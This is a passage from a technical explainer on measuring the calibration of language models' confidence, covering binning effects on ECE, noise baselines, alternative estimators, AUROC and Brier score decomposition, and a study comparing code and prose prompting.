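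Other comparisons also mostly favor consistency. Lyu and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where lower is better. GPT-4's score, averaged over several reasoning tasks and prompts, was 0.119 with sample agreement and 0.181 with stated percentages. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested GPT-4o on HoVER, a set of claims to verify. Its ECE was 0.400 with stated confidence and 0.273 with a measure of whether its judgments stayed consistent under different assumptions.

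However, stated confidence isn't always poorly calibrated. Michael and colleagues found that its ECE was usually slightly lower than that of answer-token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the ECE of stated confidence on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. It was 0.082 for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and 0.354 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company.

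## How much does the result depend on the bins and the number of questions?

Binning can make ECE too low or too high. Wide bins make it too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel. Narrow bins make it too high, because each holds few answers, so its measured accuracy differs from the true value by chance. With a fixed number of questions, changing the bin width to reduce one error increases the other.

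### Wide bins hide miscalibration

Suppose 50 answers have confidence 0.45 and are all correct, while another 50 have confidence 0.55 and are all wrong. With five equal-width bins, all 100 fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 0.5, so the measured ECE is 0. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.55 at each level of confidence, so the true ECE is 0.55.

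Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, for any set of bins, some pattern of right and wrong answers has a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. They also prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never higher than the true error.

This happens to a lesser degree with real models. Kumar and colleagues measured an image classifier's calibration error on 25,000 pictures, using the version that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins.

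The extreme case occurs only if accuracy jumps up and down within a bin, which is unusual. Roelofs and colleagues found that curves that only rise with confidence fit the accuracy of ten image classifiers well.

### Narrow bins add noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a real test. Its accuracy in each bin will be a little above or below its confidence by chance, and ECE adds up these differences regardless of sign.

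Suppose such a model gives four answers with confidence 0.5. Each answer is as likely to be right as wrong, which makes 16 equally likely outcomes:

| Correct answers | Outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 of 16 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 8 of 16 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 of 16 | 0.5 |

The average gap is (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5) / 16, or about 0.19. If the model gives 32 answers, all with confidence very close to 0.5, and we sort them into eight bins of four, the expected gap in every bin is 0.19. The expected ECE is therefore also 0.19, although the true ECE is 0.

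For larger bins, a normal approximation is easier:

expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / k)

Here p is the true accuracy in the bin and k is the number of answers. The 0.8 is √(2/π), the average distance of a standard normal variable from 0. With p = 0.5 and k = 132, the expected gap is about 0.035. Ten such bins hold 1,320 answers, almost exactly the size of the GSM8K test set, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.035.

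If n answers are split equally among M bins, each bin holds k = n/M answers, so the noise is proportional to √(M/n). Quadrupling the number of questions halves the noise, and quadrupling the number of bins doubles it.

The result is similar when confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated model then has an expected squared error just under M/(6n), where M is the number of bins and n is the number of answers. Its square root is 0.20 for eight bins and 32 answers, and 0.036 for ten bins and 1,319 answers.

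There is less noise when confidence is close to 0 or 1. Suppose 16 of the 32 answers have confidence 1.0, and the rest are split evenly between 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model gets all 16 answers at 1.0 right, so only the other 16 add noise, and the expected ECE falls to about 0.08. Similarly, if the true accuracy in the ten GSM8K bins is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expected ECE is 0.021 instead of 0.035. A more accurate prompt will therefore tend to have a slightly lower measured ECE than a less accurate one, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

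### What can 32 or 1,319 questions detect?

An ECE has to be well above the expected noise to be evidence of miscalibration. The table applies the calculation above to both test sizes, with a true accuracy of 0.5:

| | 32 questions, 8 bins | 1,319 questions, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ECE under perfect calibration | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| Level that ECE exceeds by chance less than 5% of the time | 0.28 | 0.05 |
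| Difference between two prompts that chance rarely produces | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

In the last row, the lower figure is for two prompts that are both close to perfect calibration, and the higher figure is for two that are clearly overconfident in every bin. Both figures treat the errors under the two prompts as independent. If the prompts tend to fail on the same questions, comparing them question by question can detect somewhat smaller differences.

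Repeat Copy has 32 questions, and with that few we should expect an ECE of 0.2 even from a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences. Only very large differences between prompts are therefore evidence of a real effect. With 1,319 questions, a difference of 0.05 is probably real, but a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance.

Using fewer bins helps only partly. With three bins, the expected ECE for 32 questions is still about 0.12. With one bin, ECE is just the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and its expected value is 0.07.

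Roelofs and colleagues reached similar conclusions by simulating models with known calibration errors. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect a model's error only if it was above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. They measured error by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these thresholds don't apply exactly to ordinary ECE.

If the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the error from wide bins shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of bins, while the error from noise grows in proportion to √(M/n), where n is the number of questions. Hanada and Futami show that making M proportional to the cube root of n balances the two errors. The cube root is about 3 for Repeat Copy's 32 questions and 11 for GSM8K's 1,319, so the usual ten bins are reasonable for GSM8K and too many for Repeat Copy.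 The rule gives only a proportion, so these numbers are a rough guide.

### Does the number of bins matter in practice?

It often matters little when confidence takes many different values. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, with 1,000 questions per language. They took confidence from the probability of the chosen option, and recalculated ECE with 5 to 25 equal-width bins for two models, Llama 3 and Aya, a model built for many languages:

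| Model and language | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins | 25 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, English | 3.2% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3, other languages | 17.9% | 23.1% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 23.1% |
| Aya, English | 19.9% | 20.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Aya, other languages | 25.9% | 26.8% | 27.5% | 28.3% | 28.3% |

With ten or more bins, Llama 3's ECE in other languages varies by no more than half a percentage point, and Aya's figures rise by at most 1.5 points. With only five bins, Llama 3's ECE in other languages is about 5 points lower, probably because gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel inside the wide bins. The main finding, that both models are worse calibrated outside English, holds for every number of bins.

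Llama 3's ECE in English is less stable, nearly doubling between 5 and 25 bins, but noise could explain much of this. For 1,000 answers at the model's English accuracy of 61%, the formula above gives noise of up to about 3% with 5 bins and 6% with 25. These limits are close to the measured values, so Llama 3 may be almost perfectly calibrated in English. When the true error is small, the measured ECE can depend mostly on the choice of bins.

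The number of bins can also matter when confidence clusters at a few values, as stated confidence usually does. Suppose a model states 0.95 for 500 answers and gets 97% of them right, then states 1.0 for another 500 and gets 98% right. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.975, so ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two values fall in different bins, each with a gap of 0.02, so ECE is 0.02. Changing the bins here moves 500 answers at once, while answers with evenly spread confidence would be regrouped more gradually. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model discussed below, going from 10 to 20 bins changed ECE by roughly 13%.

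Clustering is harmless if every value has its own bin, as ten bins can ensure for agreement among ten samples.

### Simulating a perfectly calibrated model

The most direct way to find out how much of an ECE is noise is to calculate what a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences:

1. Keep the model's actual confidence for every answer.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong at random, with a probability of being right equal to its confidence.
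3. Calculate ECE from these simulated results, with the same bins as before.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.

The average of the simulated ECEs is the baseline expected from noise alone. The fraction of simulated ECEs at least as high as the measured one is a p-value, the probability of an ECE at least that high if the model were perfectly calibrated.

Lane recommends using such p-values to understand the data rather than as a strict test. No real model is perfectly calibrated, so with enough questions every model would fail it.

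In the earlier worked example, the model answered 100 questions at four levels of confidence, and its ECE was 0.10. The baseline for those confidences is about 0.046. The three lower levels account for 0.06 of the measured ECE, which could easily be due to chance. The other 0.04 comes from four wrong answers with confidence 1.0, which can't be due to chance because a calibrated model is never wrong at that confidence.

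This can make the p-value very strict for sample agreement. If all ten samples agree on every one of 1,000 questions, every simulated ECE is 0, so a single wrong answer gives a p-value of 0. One wrong answer is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a model can give ten identical answers without being certain. Comparing the measured ECE with the average baseline is more informative here, because it shows a difference of only 0.001.

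### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different set of questions. Researchers draw a new set of the same size from the original questions, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate ECE on the new set, repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

Zhou and colleagues did this 2,000 times for each of eight models. For Llama 3, the interval was 3.9% to 8.8% in English and 20.7% to 24.8% in other languages. The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the difference is real. They also don't overlap for four of the other seven models.

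However, bootstrap intervals for ECE tend to be too high. Llama 3's measured ECE in English was 4.6%, close to the bottom of its interval. The original sample already contains noise, and each resample adds more. If a model is perfectly calibrated and each bin holds many questions, the average bootstrap ECE is about √2 (1.4) times the ECE of the original sample, because the two sources of noise are equal and independent.

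For the same reason, an interval that excludes 0 is not evidence of miscalibration. Almost every resampled ECE is above 0, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so the simulated baseline is the better check.

A bootstrap is more useful for comparing two prompts on the same questions. Each draw should keep the two answers to a question together and calculate the difference between the ECEs. Much of the upward bias then cancels if the prompts have similar accuracy and confidence, but not if one is much more accurate.

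### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the monotonic sweep, a method that assumes accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one bin at a time. When a bin has lower accuracy than the bin before it, the method treats the drop as noise and goes back to the previous number of bins.

Suppose the accuracies are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 with three bins, and 0.40, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90 with four. Accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.60 between the second and third of the four bins, so the sweep uses three bins.

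Roelofs and colleagues tested the sweep on simulated data that imitated ten image classifiers and found it less biased than standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins. They also used each measure to choose among three methods of correcting a classifier's confidence. Using the sweep led them to the best method for seven of the ten classifiers, while using standard ECE did so for three.

Moore and colleagues used the sweep for 30 open language models because it reduces the bias from binning. Its weakness is that it assumes accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. If a model really is less accurate at some higher level of confidence, the sweep stops early and may hide the problem in a wide bin. On a small test it can also stop early by chance. With 32 questions, if the 16 less confident answers happen to be more accurate than the other 16, it uses only one bin. The sweep also needs a rule for tied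 confidence values, because it puts an equal number of answers in each bin.

### Subtracting the noise

Debiasing keeps the bins and subtracts an estimate of the noise. This is simplest for squared gaps. If a bin has k answers and accuracy a, chance adds about a(1 − a)/(k − 1) to its squared gap. The corrected estimate is:

squared error = Σ (k / n) × [gap² − a(1 − a)/(k − 1)], summed over the bins

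Kumar and colleagues took this method from weather forecasting and proved that it needs far fewer answers than the uncorrected estimate. The number needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than the number of bins.

The estimate can be negative. For example, if a bin has four answers, each with confidence 0.5, and two are right, the gap is 0 and the correction makes the bin's contribution −0.08. A bin with a single answer has no correction, because the formula would divide by 0.

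Ordinary ECE has no such simple formula, so Kumar and colleagues suggest a simulation. They draw a new accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution around the observed accuracy, calculate ECE, and repeat this many times. They estimate the noise as the average simulated ECE minus the measured ECE, then subtract it from the measured ECE. In their experiments on two sets of images, the result was much closer to the true binned error than the standard estimate was, especially with many bins or few answers.

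When calibration is perfect, the simulation removes only part of the noise. The average simulated ECE is about 1.4 times the measured ECE, so the correction subtracts about 40% of the measured ECE. The noise of 0.035 in the GSM8K example would fall to about 0.02. A bin where every answer is right gets no correction, because its simulated accuracy doesn't vary. Such bins are common when there are few answers.

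Debiasing also doesn't correct for gaps that cancel inside bins. Nor does a small debiased error mean a model will pass a formal test of calibration. *T-Cal* (2022) compared debiased error with test results for image classifiers and found no clear relation.

### Smoothing instead of binning

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a weighted average. Each answer's residual is 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the confidence. At each point on the confidence scale, SmoothECE averages the residuals of nearby answers, giving closer ones more weight. It then averages the absolute values of these local averages along the scale, giving more weight to regions with more answers.

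Changing a confidence from 0.899 to 0.901 can move an answer into a different bin, but it makes almost no difference with smoothing. SmoothECE sets the amount of smoothing automatically, in proportion to the calibration error it reports. In an example from the paper, ECE was 0.161 with 15 bins and SmoothECE was 0.138, with a margin of 0.016.

SmoothECE's main drawback is that it measures something slightly different from ECE. With unlimited data, it can be lower than the true ECE but never higher, so researchers can't compare it directly with published ECEs. It also uses absolute values, so noise still makes it positive for a perfectly calibrated model.

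The amount of smoothing matters as much as the number of bins. Nakkiran and colleagues used a fixed smoothing width of 0.05 for their language models' reliability diagrams. This makes the diagrams easier to compare but blurs differences between confidences less than 0.05 apart. When Roelofs and colleagues tested an older smoothing method, it had the least bias of any method for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones.

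### Measuring on held-out answers

Noise inflates ECE because the same answers determine both the direction of each gap and its size. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses different answers for direction and size. It splits the answers into five parts and uses four to learn whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence. Each answer in the fifth part then contributes its confidence minus its correctness where the prediction is overconfidence, and its correctness minus its confidence where the prediction is underconfidence. The process is repeated with each part taking a turn as the fifth, and the results are averaged.

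For example, suppose the model appears overconfident at 0.9 in the first four parts. If it gets seven of ten held-out answers at that confidence level right, the average contribution is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If it gets all ten right, the contribution is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, whereas standard ECE would count a gap of 0.1.

If the predicted direction is correct, the expected contribution is the true gap, and if it is wrong, the expected contribution is negative. The estimate is therefore never too high on average, and for a perfectly calibrated model it averages 0. (Berta and colleagues replace negative totals with 0, which brings back a little upward bias.)

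The held-out method was tested on 176 classifiers with two possible answers, using simulated labels so the true ECE was known. Versions of the method overestimated the ECE on 13% to 34% of the tests, compared with 69% to 98% for most methods that use the same answers for both steps. The default version typically recovered 84% of the true ECE.

But the method was not clearly more accurate than 15 equal-count bins, and methods without held-out data ranked models by their ECE better. Every test had at least 915 answers, and none of the classifiers was a language model. With 32 questions, the method would have to learn the direction of the gaps between confidence and accuracy from about 26 answers.

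### Multiplying neighboring answers

The ranking estimator of Chatterjee and Barber also needs no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's residual by the next answer's residual, and averages the products. Neighboring answers have almost the same confidence, so any real gap between confidence and accuracy affects both residuals, and its square remains in the average. The random parts of the residuals are independent, so their products average to 0.

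The estimate measures the squared error, so researchers have to take its square root to get a number on the same scale as ECE. For example, if the true gap is 0.1 everywhere, the estimate should be about 0.01. On average it can't be higher than the true squared error, and in tests on simulated data and four language classifiers it was usually closer to the true value than binned estimates were.

The estimator avoids the upward bias, but it varies a lot from sample to sample. Chatterjee and Barber give a formula for this variation under perfect calibration. With confidence around 0.5 and 1,319 answers, the estimate must exceed 0.011 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.11. With 32 answers, the typical gap must exceed 0.27.

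The basic version also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, which is never true when confidence is the agreement among ten samples and there are more than ten questions. Chatterjee and Barber extend the method to handle ties, but bins already work well for data with ties. The remaining problem is noise, which the simulated baseline measures directly.

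## What can a low calibration error hide?

A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and reports a confidence of 0.7 for every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. But the 30 wrong answers have the same confidence as the 70 right ones. Wang and colleagues give this example, as do Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

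*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) points out that anyone can always achieve this kind of calibration by estimating a model's accuracy from a sample and using that number as the confidence for every answer.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 0.9 for every answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a model with the same accuracy whose confidence flags the wrong 10%, and attributes that model's usefulness to calibration, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee that wrong answers will be flagged.

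### Two models with the same ECE

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Model A | 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 60 | 54 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 |

Both models' confidence is 0.1 higher than their accuracy at every level, so both have an ECE of 0.10. But Model B's confidence is much more informative, because its accuracy drops from 90% to 40% between the two levels, while Model A's drops only from 80% to 60%.

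AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

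Pairing each of the 70 correct answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence, with ties counted as half. For Model A, the correct answer has higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, and 1,000 pairs are ties, so AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or 0.62. For Model B, the correct answer has higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and 708 are ties, so AUROC is 0.79. A model with constant confidence has only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

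AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't detect miscalibration. Halving all of Model B's confidences would leave its AUROC at 0.79 but raise its ECE from 0.10 to 0.30.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and found that a well-calibrated model isn't necessarily good at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones by confidence. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, describe calibration and ranking as nearly uncorrelated across those models.

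Zhou and colleagues report results for Llama 3 on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in 122 language variants. The model's ECE was lower in Oromo (2.4%) than in English (4.0%), but its AUROC was 0.53 in Oromo, barely better than chance, and 0.88 in English. With 400 questions per language, noise could explain the difference in ECE, but the difference in AUROC is far too large to be noise.

AUROC can also mislead when a test includes several answers to each question. Xi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from a model's internal state. Its AUROC was up to 0.91 over all answers from Qwen3-14B, but only 0.65 when they compared answers to the same question. The classifier had mostly learned which questions the model could answer, which helps little in choosing between answers to the same question.

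### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. It depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can be split into parts with a short calculation.

Take a group of answers with confidence p and accuracy q. Their average squared error is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

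The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second term remains even if the gap is 0, because some answers are right and others wrong at the same confidence. The total is lowest when p = q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

If a is the overall accuracy and w is each group's share of the answers, averaging over all the groups gives:

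Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the full derivation. The three terms measure different things:

- The calibration term, Σ w(p − q)², is like ECE but squares the gaps. Its usual name is reliability, although lower is better.
- Resolution, Σ w(q − a)², measures how much accuracy varies between levels of confidence. Higher is better, so the formula subtracts it.
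- The base-rate term, a(1 − a), depends only on overall accuracy. Its usual name is uncertainty.

For the two models above and a constant confidence of 0.7, the terms are:

| | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Constant 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Model B has the best Brier score because of its higher resolution. Model A does no better than the constant, because its miscalibration cancels the small benefit of its resolution. The formula is exact here because all the answers in a group have the same confidence. With wider bins, it leaves a small remainder.

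The base-rate term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models with different accuracy. A model that guesses among four options and reports a confidence of 0.25 gets 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 gets 0.24, a worse score, though it is just as well calibrated and much more accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that several did worse than calibrated guessing despite reasonable accuracy. Changing the prompt usually changes accuracy, so part of any difference in Brier score between two prompts usually comes from the base-rate term.

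### Choosing which answers to accept

When a system accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those accepted answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, and a risk-coverage curve plots the trade-off.

A user who needs 90% accuracy can use 60 of Model B's 100 answers, the ones with confidence 1.0, but none of Model A's, because even Model A's more confident answers are right only 80% of the time. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) included a test of this kind and noted that many models can identify harder questions even when their probabilities are wrong.

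*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It compares several sources of confidence for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 10,705 questions, nearly all from the SQuAD reading test. The model got about 81% right. The last two columns give the share of answers a system could accept while keeping the accepted answers 90% or 95% accurate.

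| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Accepted at 90% | Accepted at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same model asked to grade the answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Laya, a separate model built for such judgments | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Answer-token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
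| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

The three confidence sources with the lowest ECE were the least useful at the 95% target, and the source with the highest ECE was by far the most useful. Stated confidence took only eight distinct values, mostly close to the model's overall accuracy, so it was nearly constant. The trained classifier was underconfident but ranked the answers well.

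Miscalibration like the classifier's is easier to fix than poor ranking. Alves and Vermeersch adjusted the classifier's confidences with Platt scaling, a simple curve that kept their order. Its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, while its AUROC stayed the same. No adjustment that preserves the order could improve the ranking of the stated confidences. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it was trained on graded answers to similar questions and the other four sources were not.

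Comparing many risk-coverage curves requires a summary number. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, mainly use the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much rejecting the least confident answers reduces errors, compared with a perfect ranking. It is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, and it depends little on accuracy. They also report AUGRC, the share of all questions that a system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. A model can improve its AUGRC by ranking its answers better or by getting more of them right.

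### One set of questions, and the groups within it

An ECE measured on one set of questions may not hold for another. If the model that always reports 0.7 moves to harder questions and gets 40% right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. Matta and colleagues point out that if we keep only the questions a model got wrong, accuracy is 0 in every bin, so the ECE equals the average confidence.

The differences are large in practice. Xi and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on four sets of factual questions:

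| Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 |

ECE nearly quadrupled as accuracy fell, even though the model and the source of confidence stayed the same. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on harder questions, especially since an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed 1 − accuracy, which is small on an easy test.

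Opposite errors can also cancel within a single test. Suppose a model answers 50 algebra questions and 50 history questions, all with confidence 0.7, and gets 45 of the algebra questions and 25 of the history questions right. Overall accuracy is 70%, so ECE is 0. But the model is underconfident by 0.2 in algebra and overconfident by 0.2 in history. Narrower bins can't reveal this, because all the answers have the same confidence. With the same bins, the ECE of a whole test is never higher than the average of its groups' ECEs, weighted by group size, and it can be much lower.

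*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses the term grouping loss for this problem, in which a calibrated model's confidence is far from the true probability for certain types of question. Checking each subject separately helps only if we know which groups to check. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) instead train a network to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then average the errors among neighbors. They tested 12 language models on four benchmarks and found that these hidden differences were common but varied by model. Some models had a similar bias throughout a benchmark, while others were overconfident on some groups of questions and underconfident on others.

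Differences in calibration between languages also limit attempts to correct confidence. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same correction to Llama 3's confidence in 15 languages, its average ECE rose slightly, from 22.4% to 23.4%. Llama 3 was close to calibrated in English and underconfident in most other languages, so no single correction suited them all.

### Only the chosen answer

ECE usually covers only the answer a model chooses. Berta and colleagues explain that binning full sets of probabilities becomes impractical with more than two options. Suppose a model always gives its first choice a confidence of 0.6 and its second choice 0.4. If the first choice is right 60% of the time, ECE is 0, even if the second choice is right only 10% of the time. The error in the second probability matters to a doctor deciding which other diagnoses to test for.

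A model can have a low ECE for the answers it chooses even if its confidences in competing answers don't add up to 1. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 responses from a Qwen reasoning model to each of 1,500 factual questions, asked for its confidence in each response, and added up the confidences in the different answers to each question. The totals differed from 1 by about 5 on average, so the model was often nearly certain of several incompatible answers. In this case, its confidence was also badly calibrated. Sample agreement avoids the inconsistency because the shares of all the different answers always add up to 1.

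Confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own than in those presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

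### Llama 3 in Chinese

ECE and the Brier score can rank the same results very differently. In Zhou and colleagues' test of 15 languages, Llama 3's ECE was worst in Chinese, at 41.9%, but its Brier score there was 0.196, the second best of the 14 non-English languages after Yoruba's 0.194.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in accuracy. Llama 3 answered only 23.1% of the Chinese questions correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its average confidence was 23.2%. They argue that the Brier score rewards uniformly low confidence when most answers are wrong, while ECE still detects mismatches within bins. They conclude that calibration measures shouldn't be interpreted when accuracy is at or below chance.

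The paper's explanation of the Brier score is convincing. A model that answered 23.1% of questions correctly and always reported a confidence of 0.231 would have a Brier score of 0.178. Llama 3 had almost the same score in English, 0.176, even though it answered 61% of those questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC in Chinese was 0.51.

The ECE is harder to explain. If confidence clusters near 23% and accuracy is 23%, ECE should be low. It also can't exceed the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness for individual answers, because grouping answers can only cancel differences. Zhou and colleagues report an average confidence of 22.2% for correct answers and 23.6% for wrong ones, which gives an upper limit of:

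0.231 × (1 − 0.222) + 0.769 × 0.236 ≈ 0.36

The reported ECE of 0.419 is above this limit, so the figures can't all have been calculated from the same confidences with the standard formula. The case is good evidence that a useless model can have a low Brier score, but weak evidence about ECE.

### Why report ECE at all?

ECE is easy to interpret because, as Berta and colleagues note, it can be read as the average amount by which a model's probabilities are wrong. By contrast, a Brier score of 0.16 means little without the model's accuracy, and an AUROC of 0.79 doesn't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

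Anyone who acts on a stated probability needs it to be accurate. Suppose accepting a right answer gains $1, accepting a wrong one loses $4, and rejecting an answer costs nothing. Accepting an answer is then worthwhile only if its probability of being right is above 0.8. A user who follows Model B's confidence accepts the 60 answers at 1.0 and gains $54 − $24 = $30. Halving all of Model B's confidences would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the user would then reject every answer and gain nothing.

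ECE also limits how much such errors can cost. In this example, a user who trusts the confidence makes the wrong decision only if the 0.8 threshold lies between confidence and accuracy. The expected loss on such an answer is at most the gap between confidence and accuracy times $5, the difference between gaining $1 and losing $4. On average, the user therefore loses at most $5 × ECE per answer compared with someone who knows the true accuracy at each confidence level. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) calls measures with this kind of guarantee actionable.

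The guarantee covers only the loss from misreading the confidence, not the loss from having uninformative confidence. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, but the user can do no better than reject every answer, which gains nothing. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC.

The guarantee also applies to the true ECE, which a test can only estimate. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* shows that, in general, data can confirm a low ECE only when confidence is limited to a fixed set of discrete values. Confidence measured as agreement among ten samples meets this condition.

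## Are models better calibrated when they reason in code than in prose?

In the main study that tests this directly, models were usually better calibrated when they reasoned in code, but the advantage depended on the model. Kabra and colleagues, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2024, compared code prompts with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts in 20 pairs of results. Code had the lower ECE in 15 pairs: all ten with OpenAI models, but only five of the ten with Llama 2. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

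### How the test worked

The team tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and two sizes of Llama 2, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training data for all four included some code. Each model answered the questions in the five benchmarks described earlier with both a CoT prompt and a code prompt. The benchmarks range in size from 32 questions in Repeat Copy to 1,319 in GSM8K.

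Confidence was sample agreement among ten responses per question, which the team chose because the OpenAI models didn't provide token probabilities.

The team sampled at temperature 1.0 and turned off nucleus sampling, which drops unlikely tokens, so the program drew each token with the probability the model assigned to it. The share of samples with a given answer is therefore a direct, though noisy, estimate of how likely the model is to give that answer.

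The team took the CoT prompts from earlier work on that method where they existed and the code prompts from Gao and colleagues, adapting both where necessary. Each benchmark had one prompt of each kind, so the study compares particular prompts, and their examples differ in more than format. In one Date Understanding example, 2015 is 36 hours away and the task is to find the date one week from today. The prose solution works out that today is December 30, 2014, but then gives the answer as January 5, a day too early. The program for the same question would print the correct date, January 6.

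The team ran each comparison only once, and they warn that another run at this temperature could give different results.

### The 20 comparisons

| Model | Benchmark | ECE, prose | ECE, code | Accuracy, prose | Accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.03 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| | GSM8K Hard | 0.15 | 0.07 | 24.0% | 71.3% |
| | Date Understanding | 0.19 | 0.11 | 60.7% | 72.4% |
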